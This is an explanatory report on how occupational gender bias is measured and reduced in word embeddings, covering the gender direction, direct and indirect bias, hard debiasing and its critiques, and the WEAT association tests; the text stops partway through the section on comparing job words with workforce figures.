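# Gender and occupation bias in static and contextual word embeddings

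## What word embeddings are and what occupational gender bias means

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word in a computer program. Programs that search, translate or classify text use these vectors because words with related meanings get similar numbers, so what a program learns about "doctor" carries over in part to "physician". The numbers are derived from large collections of text, and they reflect patterns of word use in those texts as well as the meanings of the words. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined a widely used embedding built from Google News articles. In it, "nurse" and "receptionist" were closer to "she" than to "he", and "architect" and "captain" were closer to "he", although none of these jobs is limited to one gender by definition. Researchers have since measured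 similar gender associations in many other embeddings, including newer ones that work differently.

### From neighbouring words to vectors

Linguists proposed in the 1950s that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The usual slogan, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from the British linguist J.R. Firth. Brunila and LaViolette (2022) note in *What company do words keep?* that Firth often shares credit for the theory with the American linguist Zellig Harris. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate the idea in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic, served over rice and dressed with salty sauces, will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts.

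The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count. For each word, a program goes through a corpus (a body of text) and records how often every other word appears within, for instance, four words on either side. Jurafsky and Martin give counts from Wikipedia, of which two columns are enough for a picture:

| Word | Times near "pie" | Times near "computer" |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,670 |
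| information | 5 | 3,325 |

Each row is a two-dimensional vector, which can be drawn as an arrow from the origin of a graph with "pie" on one axis and "computer" on the other. The arrow for "cherry" runs almost exactly along the "pie" axis, while the arrows for "digital" and "information" run along the "computer" axis.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two such arrows. The calculation multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both arrows:

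cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With the two columns above, it is about 0.006 for "cherry" and "information" and more than 0.999 for "digital" and "information". When Jurafsky and Martin add a third column, for the neighbour "data", these figures change only slightly, to 0.018 and 0.996. Dividing by length matters because frequent words have longer arrows. The arrow for "information" is twice as long as the one for "digital", and without the division a common word would look similar to many others just because it is common.

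A high cosine between two words can reflect different kinds of connection. In one word2vec experiment, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools when the context window was two words on either side, and characters from the same books, such as "Dumbledore", when it was five. Likewise, a job word can lie near "she" for several reasons, which the cosine alone does not distinguish.

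### Static embeddings: word2vec and GloVe

Raw counts produce vectors as long as the vocabulary, mostly filled with zeros. Modern embeddings are much shorter, commonly a few hundred numbers, and a program learns the numbers instead of using raw counts. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-known method, which Google released as the software word2vec. One version predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, called skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word.

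Jurafsky and Martin describe a common form of skip-gram step by step. Every word starts with a random vector. The program then moves through the corpus, and when it finds "apricot" next to "jam", it treats the pair as a correct answer. It also draws a few random words, such as "matrix" and "Tolstoy", and treats their pairing with "apricot" as wrong answers. For a target word with vector w and a candidate neighbour with vector c, the model's estimate that the two really belong together is

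P = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · w))

The program adjusts the vectors slightly so that P rises for "jam" and falls for "matrix" and "Tolstoy", and repeats this over the whole corpus. (Each word has two vectors, one as target and one as neighbour. Users of the finished embedding either add them together or keep only the target vector.) Two words that never occur side by side can still end up close if they share the same neighbours. The program receives no explicit information about gender, but if "her" often appears near "nurse", the same training step moves their vectors closer together, as it does for "apricot" and "jam".

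Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", which gave Bolukbasi and colleagues the title of their paper. Such analogies are weaker evidence of bias than a measured distance, because the search method used by Mikolov and colleagues excludes the words in the question, so it cannot return "computer programmer" even if the embedding treats the two genders equally.

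GloVe (Global Vectors; Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) reaches a similar result by counting how often words occur near each other across a whole corpus. It starts from ratios of co-occurrence probabilities. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while the ratio for "gas" was only 0.085. The ratio was close to 1 for "water", which is related to both words, and for "fashion", which is unrelated to them. The ratio therefore isolates what distinguishes "ice" from "steam". To build such ratios into the vectors, GloVe fits the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, to the logarithm of how often the words occur together. Rare pairs get less weight because their counts are noisy.

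Both methods produce a table with one vector per word. This report calls such a table a static embedding because the vector for "nurse" is the same in every sentence. Static embeddings remain in use. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) published new GloVe vectors for English in *A New Pair of GloVes*, partly because the 2014 vectors had no entry for "covid". They consider static embeddings still valuable where data or computing power is scarce and where researchers want to inspect what a model has learned.

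### Contextual embeddings: ELMo and BERT

Giving each word a single vector is a drawback when a word has several uses. In GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "play" are mostly about sport, including "playing", "game" and "football". *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which computes a new vector for each word in each sentence. For "play" in a sentence about a baseball fielder, the nearest match was in another sentence about skill in sport, while for "play" in a sentence about Broadway, it was in one about actors.

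ELMo first converts a word's characters into a vector that does not yet depend on the sentence. That vector enters a two-layer network that runs in both directions. In each layer, one half works from left to right and learns to predict the next word, while the other works from right to left and learns to predict the previous one. The system joins the two halves at every layer. A word therefore has three vectors, one from the character stage and one from each layer, and a program that uses ELMo learns how to weight them for its task. Peters and colleagues found the first network layer slightly better for identifying parts of speech and the second slightly better for telling word senses apart.

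BERT, developed at Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), differs from ELMo in both its input and its training. It splits text into pieces from a fixed list of 30,000, so a common word may be one piece and a rare word several. During training, the program picks 15% of the pieces at random, and BERT has to predict them from the rest of the text. The program replaces 80% of the chosen pieces with a mask marker and 10% with random pieces, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. These exceptions are meant to keep BERT from depending on the marker, which never appears in ordinary text. BERT can use the words to the left and right of a gap together at every layer, whereas ELMo joins two readings that each run in one direction.

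A static embedding gives "nurse" the same vector in "The nurse said she was leaving" and "The nurse said he was leaving". In ELMo, the right-to-left half processes "she" or "he" before it reaches "nurse", so the two vectors differ. In BERT, the pronoun also affects the vector for "nurse". This helps a program work out who was leaving, but it complicates any measurement of bias. Part of the gender association in the first sentence's vector is correct information about one particular nurse, so a researcher who wants to know about the word in general has to choose which sentences to use. The researcher also has to choose a layer with ELMo and, with BERT, a rule for combining the pieces when a job title has been split.

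### What counts as occupational gender bias

Occupational gender bias in a word embedding is an unequal association of a gender-neutral job word with male and female words. "Nurse" lies fairly close to both "woman" and "man", since all three words refer to people, so Bolukbasi and colleagues did not treat closeness to "woman" as a sign of bias in itself. A difference between the two distances does suggest bias, but only for words that are neutral by definition. "Businesswoman" and "waitress" should lie nearer to the female words, just as "brother" should lie nearer to "man".

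This statistical definition leaves open where the inequality comes from. One possible source is the workforce. If most nurses are women, accurate writing about nurses will contain more female words, and Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, review evidence that the gender lean of job words follows the share of women who hold the jobs. Another possible source is people's beliefs about gender. Durrheim and colleagues also describe an experiment in which online workers rated 54 words, among them "boxing", "nanny" and "salad", as more masculine or more feminine. The ratings had a very high correlation (0.88) with the words' positions in a Google News embedding, though not all the words were jobs.

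People's beliefs about jobs are partly beliefs about who does them, so word embeddings can match both those beliefs and actual employment. But associations in text sometimes do not change with employment. In a study of English-language books from 1800 to 1990, which Durrheim and colleagues also cover, the association of women with family and of men with careers weakened over time, but the association of women with homemaking did not, even though women's employment changed greatly.

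The third source is the way people write, including how often they mention each gender. If newspapers report on men more than on women, a job word can end up close to male words even if the job has no special link to men. People also tend to state gender only when it is unexpected. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that this makes "male nurse" several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" far more frequent than "male quarterback". A simple count of these phrases would make nursing look more masculine than playing quarterback, but the embedding still placed "nurse" nearer to "female" than to "male". Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which uses a word's relations to the whole vocabulary, not just direct pairings. They say only that embeddings may avoid the problem in some cases. A score for a single occupation cannot show how much of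 it comes from who does the job, what people believe about it, or how people write.

### Tests on vectors, tests on tasks, and two genders

Most of the measurements described so far are tests on vectors, which establish where a job word lies. A task-level test measures what a complete system does, usually by comparing its outputs for two inputs that differ only in gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a biased embedding could affect a task. Someone searches for a computer science PhD student at a university whose directory has 127 almost identical student pages. If the search engine relies on an embedding in which computing terms lie nearer to male names, it could rank John's page above Mary's solely because of their names. The step from vector to ranking needs testing, because other components of the system may weaken or strengthen the effect. With BERT, the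 vectors themselves also change, because developers normally adapt the model to a task by further training. This changes all of its internal numbers, so the vectors that a researcher scored beforehand differ somewhat from those in the finished product.

Nearly all of this work treats gender as two categories. It places every occupation on a scale between female words and male words, which cannot measure how a text treats people who are neither men nor women. The older vocabularies would also have made that hard to study. Carlson and colleagues list "nonbinary" among the words that are in their new Wikipedia and newswire vectors but missing from the 2014 set. In the chapters that follow, "gender bias" means a difference between female and male unless otherwise stated.

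When contextual embeddings appeared, it was unclear how far the findings of 2016 still applied. A static embedding gives "nurse" a single vector that combines all its uses, including stereotyped ones, whereas a contextual embedding gives it a vector that depends on the sentence. But ELMo and BERT also learn from large amounts of human writing, and nothing in their training removes the patterns that the static methods picked up. *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas, 2019) examined whether ELMo's vectors carry gender bias at all, and whether they carry less of it than static ones. Researchers who work with patients' records later studied the problem in medical models, where gender bias could affect care.

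## Scoring occupations against a gender direction, and what debiasing leaves behind

To tell whether a newer embedding is less biased than an older one, we need a score for the older one. The usual method comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found a direction in the vector space that largely captures the difference between female and male words, and measured how far job words lie along it. They and others then tried to remove the bias by changing the vectors along that direction. This sharply lowered the score, but much of the gender association remained in the distances between the job words and their neighbours.

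### Finding the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with the word2vec vectors from Google News, which represent each of three million words and phrases with 300 numbers. They kept only the lower-case words and phrases of fewer than 20 characters among the 50,000 most frequent entries, which left 26,377. They then scaled every vector to length 1, so that the cosine between two vectors equals their dot product.

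The quickest way to score an occupation by gender is to subtract the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and measure how far the occupation's vector lies along the resulting direction. The occupations furthest towards "she" were "homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian". Those furthest towards "he" were "maestro", "skipper", "protege" and "philosopher". But a single pair of words is unreliable. "Man" and "grandfather" are also verbs, as in "man the station" and "grandfather a regulation", so the difference between "grandmother" and "grandfather", for example, reflects more than gender. Chance variation in the word counts also adds noise.

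To reduce these problems, the researchers combined ten "definitional pairs" of words that differ mainly in gender by definition. Three are pairs of pronouns (she–he, herself–himself and her–his), two are family words (mother–father and daughter–son), four are general words for women and men (female–male, woman–man, girl–boy and gal–guy), and the last is a pair of first names, Mary–John. To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers for words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are female or male only by stereotype, such as "sewing". They then guessed each word's gender from which member of a pair lay closer to it. With "she" and "he", 92% of the guesses were right for the definitional words and 89% for the stereotyped ones. With "female" and "male", the figures were 84% and 75%.

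The program then combines the ten pairs into one direction. For each pair, it subtracts the midpoint of the two word vectors from both, which leaves two opposite vectors, each half as long as the difference between the words. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the line along which the twenty vectors spread out most. This line mostly reflects what the pairs have in common rather than the peculiarities of a single pair, such as the second meaning of "man". The gender direction, called g, is a vector of length 1 along this line.

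A single direction is a good summary only if it accounts for much more of the variation than any other. The first component did so in the Google News embedding, whereas with ten random vectors the shares would decline slowly and evenly from the first component to the last. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, repeated the analysis with word2vec, GloVe and a third static method, FastText. The first component, the gender direction, was by far the most important, but it accounted for only about 48% of the variation among the definitional pairs. The first five together accounted for nearly 80%.

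### Direct bias

Each occupation now gets a score, which is the cosine between its vector and g. If g points from the male words towards the female ones, a positive score means that the job leans female and a negative score that it leans male. Direct bias summarises a whole list of such scores:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

Here N is a set of words that should be neutral, |N| is the number of words in it, and the sum runs over each word w in N. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, each word counts in proportion to its lean. With c = 0, any nonzero lean counts as 1, which Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. For 327 occupations and c = 1, the Google News embedding had a direct bias of 0.08.

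Suppose a list contains three jobs, with cosines of 0.20, −0.10 and 0.03. The direct bias is the mean of their absolute values, 0.11. The second job leans male and the other two lean female, but three jobs that all leaned female by the same amounts would also score 0.11. Averaging the signed cosines instead gives only 0.04, because leans in opposite directions partly cancel, and an embedding full of strong stereotypes about both genders could score near zero. Direct bias is therefore most useful alongside the individual signed scores.

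*Guilt by Association* (2026) uses a signed score, which is a concept's average cosine with five female words minus its average cosine with five male ones. Concepts with a female label averaged +0.073 and those with a male label −0.038, so the female associations were about twice as strong. Averaging absolute values across both groups would hide this difference.

It is hard to say whether 0.08 is large. It corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees from the gender direction, g, close to the 90 degrees of a word with no gender lean, but Bolukbasi and colleagues took it as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. The formula has no threshold above which an embedding counts as biased. The result also depends on the list of occupations, the method of finding g and the number of dimensions, so two direct bias figures are comparable only if the researchers made the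 same choices. The open-source toolkit Responsibly, for example, lets users derive g from one word pair, a sum of pairs or principal component analysis, according to its documentation, *Word Embedding Bias*.

### Checks against people, another embedding and the text

To find out whether the scores match human ideas of gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten crowd workers in the United States whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The questions were about stereotypes in the workers' culture, partly because people may be more comfortable discussing those than their own views. The order of the occupations on the she–he line had a correlation of 0.51 with their order in the ratings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The researchers call this a strong correlation, but many jobs must have ranked quite differently in the two lists.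 Durrheim and colleagues report a much higher correlation, 0.88, for a different, mixed list of words.

In a second check, the word2vec scores had a correlation of 0.81 with scores from GloVe vectors trained on web pages, so most of the pattern does not depend on one training method or one collection of news articles. Both checks used the line between "she" and "he" rather than the gender direction from ten word pairs, so they support the direct bias score only indirectly.

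A word's gender lean in an embedding could come from the text or from the training method. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, separated the two for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia. They used how often words occur together to calculate how strongly each word leans towards female or male words in the text, and compared this with its lean in the embedding. For 200 random neutral words, the average lean was almost the same in both, 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors. "Nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative values mean female. "Doctor" moved the other way, from −0.135 to −0.059, but leaned slightly female in both.

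Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to the many other neighbours that "nurse" shares with female words. The sizes are approximate because the calculation relies on estimated constants, and they can fall below −1 because they are not cosines. Ethayarajh and colleagues deliberately avoid dividing by the length of the word's vector because length carries information about word frequency, and they argue that the direct bias formula can overestimate an association for this reason.

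### Generated analogies and the objection to them

Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for bias in words other than occupations. Their program searched the embedding for pairs of words whose difference runs parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". For a candidate pair x and y, the score is

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y), if the distance between x and y is at most 1

and zero otherwise. For vectors of length 1, this limit corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Without it, the best male–female partner for almost any word would be "her", because "her" is much more feminine than most words, whatever they mean.

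The program returned 150 pairs, and ten crowd workers judged whether each made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least half of the workers considered 72 of the pairs appropriate, such as queen–king. The study counts 29 pairs (19%) as stereotyped and gives the threshold as five votes, but its table shows 29 pairs with six or more votes and 38 with five or more. The stated threshold would therefore give 25%. Only about ten of the 29 compare occupations, including midwife–doctor, which all ten workers called a stereotype, and interior designer–architect. Others are about sport, food or appearance, such as softball–baseball, cupcakes–pizzas and petite–lanky.

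*Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), an earlier workshop version of the work, used a longer list of 1,000 pairs. In that version, 21% of the judgements were "stereotyped" and 32% were "nonsensical", so a large share of the search results were not usable analogies.

The main objection to analogies is that, as mentioned earlier, the standard programs cannot return a word from the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, lifted this restriction in the usual method, and the answers changed:

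| Question | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to | homemaker | computer programmer |

However, the right-hand column does not prove fairness, and neither version of the query is a good test of bias. When the program could return the input words, its accuracy on a standard set of factual analogies fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because it repeated the second word of the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". A method that does this will also complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor", for reasons that have little to do with gender.

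The pair generator has a similar limitation. A word paired with itself has no difference vector, so the generator gives it a score of zero and cannot propose doctor–doctor. Its output also depends on settings that have no obvious correct value. Nissim and colleagues used it to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. It returned "doctors" with a distance limit of 0.8, "nurse" with 0.9 and "midwife" with the original limit of 1. With the full vocabulary and the original limit, it returned "gynecologist", a word just too rare to be included in the original study. That result may reflect the gender of gynecologists' patients more than the gender of gynecologists.

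Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but argue that analogies are an unsuitable way to detect them. Their objection does not apply to scoring occupations against a gender direction, because the program calculates a position for each occupation instead of choosing an answer from a restricted list.

### Indirect bias between neutral words

Two words that should both be neutral can be similar because they lean towards the same gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias, and their example is "receptionist", which lies closer to "softball" than to "football". To measure it, they split each vector into a part along the gender direction and a remainder, which they write w⊥. They then calculate how much of the similarity between two words disappears when only the remainders count:

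β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| × |v⊥|)] / (w · v)

If two unit-length word vectors have a cosine of 0.30 and components of 0.40 and 0.30 along g, gender contributes 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 to their dot product. Removing the gender components leaves 0.18 and shortens both vectors slightly, so scaling them back to length 1 raises the remaining similarity to 0.206. The similarity has fallen by 0.094, or 31% of the original 0.30, so β is 0.31.

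By this measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" and 35% of that between "waitress" and "softball". For "pitcher" and "softball" it was −1%, as expected for a word with a real connection to the game. Gender accounted for 31% of the similarity between "businessman" and "football", but only 2% of that between "footballer" and "football". Bolukbasi and colleagues admit that there is no independent way to tell how much of a similarity is really due to gender. Their formula attributes to gender only the part of a similarity that lies along g. If two jobs are close because both share neighbours with "caregiver", the formula counts that similarity as ordinary meaning, even if the shared neighbours are themselves stereotyped.

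### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing removes the gender direction from neutral words after training. It first requires a decision about which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to draw up a list of 218 gender-specific words, such as "queen" and "waitress", and trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the three million entries. All other words count as neutral, and the program changes their vectors as follows:

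new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

The subtraction removes the word vector's component along the gender direction g, and the division restores the vector's length to 1. An occupation that had a cosine of 0.20 with g now has a cosine of 0. A further step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g. Afterwards "babysit" is equally close to both. Equalising also removes legitimate differences, such as those that come from the use of "grandfather" as a verb. A milder version, soft debiasing, is designed to preserve the original similarities as far as possible, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

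The program sets direct bias to zero for every word it neutralises, so a low score afterwards is not evidence that the embedding is free of gender associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore returned to the generated analogies, where the share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19% to 6%. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy solving hardly changed, so the embedding was about as useful as before. Indirect bias also seemed to decline. "Receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out of the five occupations nearest the "softball" end of the scale, but "bookkeeper" remained among them, in fourth place.

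The method leaves gender-specific words unchanged, so its results depend heavily on which words are on that list. Ethayarajh and colleagues found "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" on it. When they tracked individual strongly gendered analogies through the procedure, only 16.5% of the appropriate ones remained, compared with 80% of the biased ones. Applying the same subtraction only to words that align more closely with stereotyped pairs such as doctor–midwife than with the definitional pairs kept 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones. The original study's evaluation was based on the new analogies the debiased embedding produced, so it could not show how many of the old ones had been lost.

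Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, tried to prevent the bias during training. Their method, GN-GloVe, reserves one number in each vector for gender and adds two requirements to normal GloVe training. The first pushes female and male words apart in the reserved number. The second keeps the remaining numbers of neutral words at right angles to the gender direction, which the program re-estimates at the start of each pass through the data. A developer can then drop the reserved number or keep it for uses such as medicine, where Zhao and colleagues consider gender information essential.

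On English Wikipedia, the average projection of occupations onto the line between "he" and "she" was 0.080 for ordinary GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.019 for GloVe after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing definitional pairs, such as waiter–waitress, from stereotyped ones. It chose the definitional pair as the most similar to he–she in 97.7% of cases, compared with 84.1% for hard-debiased GloVe and 80.2% for ordinary GloVe. However, its training had used most of these pairs as examples. On 40 questions with pairs that were new to it, GN-GloVe scored 75%, compared with 57.5% for ordinary GloVe and 25% for hard-debiased GloVe.

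### Three tests of what remains

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that both methods mostly hide the bias. In their view, a word's position along the gender direction is a good indicator of its gender association but is not the association itself. They compared the hard-debiased Google News vectors and GN-GloVe, each with its ordinary counterpart, and excluded words that are gendered by definition. They labelled each word female or male by its position between "he" and "she" in the original embedding, and in each test they checked whether that label could still be recovered from the debiased vectors.

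The clustering test takes the 500 most female and the 500 most male words and has a program sort them into two groups by similarity, without giving it the gender labels. If the vectors contained no trace of gender, the groups would match the labels for about half of the words. The groups matched the labels for 99.9% of the words in the original word2vec embedding, and still matched for 92.5% after hard debiasing.

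For the neighbour test, Gonen and Goldberg count how many of a word's nearest neighbours originally leaned male, then correlate that count with the word's own original lean. For the professions, the correlation was 0.747 when they counted neighbours in the original embedding and 0.606 when they counted them in the hard-debiased one. After debiasing, "nurse" may no longer be nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

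The third test trains a classifier, a program that learns to assign labels from examples. The researchers took the 5,000 most gendered words, gave the classifier 1,000 of them with their labels, and let it predict the other 4,000. Its accuracy was 98.25% before hard debiasing and 88.88% after it. GN-GloVe gave broadly similar results:

| Test | word2vec | Hard-debiased word2vec | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
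|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier, 4,000 words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Neither method is clearly better. GN-GloVe did more to break up the clusters, while hard debiasing made the labels harder to predict. In both debiased embeddings, common female first names stayed closer to words for family and the arts, and common male first names stayed closer to words for careers and science.

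The three tests differ in how informative they are about occupations. The most gendered words in the clustering test include "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums" on the female side and "rookie", "burly" and "training_camp" on the male side. Many of them belong to subjects such as clothing, childcare or sport, and would group by subject even if gender played no part. The test on professions measures job stereotypes more directly, and hard debiasing had a larger effect there. In terms of squared correlations, a profession's original gender lean accounted for 56% of the variation in its neighbours before debiasing and 37% after it, so the association was reduced but far from removed.

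Gonen and Goldberg consider the classifier result the most worrying in practice. They imagine a program that selects job applicants by learning from a company's past decisions. Even without access to an applicant's gender, it could learn to prefer some words typical of men's applications and extend the preference to similar words. The accuracy of 88.88% suggests that the debiased vectors would make this possible, but the study did not test such a program.

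### Why the neighbours stay in place

Hard debiasing changes one direction out of 300, and most of the similarity between two words comes from the other 299. Suppose the unit vectors for two care occupations have a cosine of 0.50 and components of 0.20 and 0.15 along g. Removing these components lowers their dot product by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, and rescaling both vectors to unit length then gives a cosine of 0.485. Both jobs now have a direct bias of zero, but they are almost as close as before. The same is true of the words around them, so stereotypically female jobs stay grouped together. This is partly intentional, because one aim of hard debiasing was to preserve similarities unrelated to gender.

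Ethayarajh and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain how a debiasing method can work as designed and still leave gender information behind. Under idealised conditions, subtracting the differences between a set of word pairs is equivalent to training on a text in which the two words in each pair are interchangeable. The guarantee covers only those pairs. If the difference between "policewoman" and "policeman" is not the same as that between "woman" and "man", a vector that is neutral for the second pair can still lean towards one word in the first. The proof also requires all the pair differences, not just their first principal component, and vectors that have not been scaled to length 1. Hard debiasing as Bolukbasi and colleagues applied it meets neither condition.

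One possible remedy is to remove more directions. *Null It Out* (2020) describes a method that trains a classifier to separate female-leaning from male-leaning words, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats the process on what is left. After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy had dropped from 100% to 49.3%, and the two clusters had practically disappeared. Removing ten learned directions reduced the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions chosen by hand, the differences between definitional pairs, reduced it only to 80.7%.

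The gender lean of a word's neighbours was more persistent. For professions, its correlation with the word's original lean fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. The type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used dropped to chance, but a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, still recovered the gender label with 85% accuracy. Whether gender information appears to remain therefore depends partly on the classifier used.

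Removing many directions may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing one well-chosen direction protects against linear classifiers about as well as the repeated procedure. The later rounds improved some other bias scores, but removing random directions had a similar effect, so those rounds were probably not removing subtler forms of gender bias. In Kresin and colleagues' experiments, removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero, and removing more barely changed it. Each further removal moved the vectors more, and words lost more of their original neighbours, including appropriate ones.

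That last problem also makes the neighbour test harder to interpret. *Null It Out* gives the example of "chemist", which can still count as male after debiasing because it is close to other scientific words that originally leaned male. "Chemist" should stay near those words, since they are related in meaning. Part of the remaining correlation of 0.606 for professions may come from such links in meaning, which the test cannot separate from stereotypes.

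## Association tests and the check against workforce figures

A direct bias score does not include an estimate of how easily it could arise by chance. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). The test compares two groups of words and calculates how unusual the difference between them is. They also used a variant of the test to compare the gender lean of 50 job words with the share of women in those jobs, and found a correlation of 0.90. If an embedding places "nurse" near female words and most nurses are women, it is debatable whether the embedding is biased or simply accurate.

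### How WEAT works

Caliskan and colleagues modelled WEAT on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into categories. People respond much faster when flowers go with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. WEAT uses the cosine between two word vectors in place of reaction time.

The test requires four lists of words. Two target sets, X and Y, contain the words under study, such as two groups of occupations. Two attribute sets, A and B, contain the words to compare them with, such as male words and female words. Each target word w first gets an association score:

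s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

The test statistic, S, is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. The effect size, d, uses means instead of sums and divides by the spread of the scores:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Here is an example with invented cosines, in which A contains male words and B female words:

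| Set | Word | Mean cosine with male words | Mean cosine with female words | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | engineer | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| X | mechanic | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| X | lawyer | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Y | nurse | 0.18 | 0.36 | −0.18 |
| Y | librarian | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| Y | teacher | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The scores in X add up to 0.27 and those in Y to −0.24, so S is 0.51. The two means are 0.09 and −0.08, and the standard deviation of all six scores is 0.112. The effect size is therefore 0.17 / 0.112, or 1.52.

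A permutation test then estimates how likely such a result would be if the division into X and Y made no difference. The program pools the target words, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way, and recalculates S each time. The p-value is the share of splits with a larger S than the original. Six words allow 20 splits, and only one of them beats the original: exchanging "lawyer" and "teacher" raises S to 0.55. The p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 splits, so much smaller p-values are possible. (In their prose, Caliskan and colleagues describe a shuffling of the attribute words, but their formula divides up the target words, as here.)

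The effect size cannot exceed 2, which it reaches when all the words within each set have the same score. It measures how cleanly the two sets separate rather than how far apart they are, so it would still be 1.52 if all six scores in the example were a tenth as large. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large, but that convention comes from experiments on people. Caliskan and colleagues stress that the "subjects" in WEAT are words, so its effect sizes and p-values do not have the same meaning. A low p-value also doesn't guarantee that different words would give a similar result.

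### The gender tests and their word lists

Three of the ten original tests concern gender. Caliskan and colleagues ran them on GloVe vectors from 840 billion words of web text and repeated them on the Google News word2vec vectors, with word lists from earlier psychological studies. The effect sizes for people come from those studies:

| Association | People | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
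| Mathematics with male words, arts with female words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science with male words, arts with female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

None of the three tests compares one group of occupations with another. The "career" list, for example, consists of general words such as "salary", "office" and "business". The results therefore concern work and fields of study in general, and we can infer little about "nurse" or "architect" from a low or high score.

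The lists are also short, with eight words in each set. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, confirmed that the original male names lay nearer to work words and the female names nearer to family words, but the difference became minor when they used a much larger list of baby names. Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, found a similar problem with the 50 pleasant and unpleasant words that WEAT uses. Tests with these words suggested no link between gender and positive words, whereas larger word lists often placed positive words nearer to the female end of the scale. An effect size of 1.81 therefore describes sixteen particular names and may overstate the difference between male and female names as a whole.

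### Comparing job words with the workforce

To study single occupations, Caliskan and colleagues used a variant called the Word Embedding Factual Association Test. It needs only one set of target words and gives each of them its own score:

score(w) = (mean cosine with female words − mean cosine with male words) / standard deviation of w's cosines with all these words

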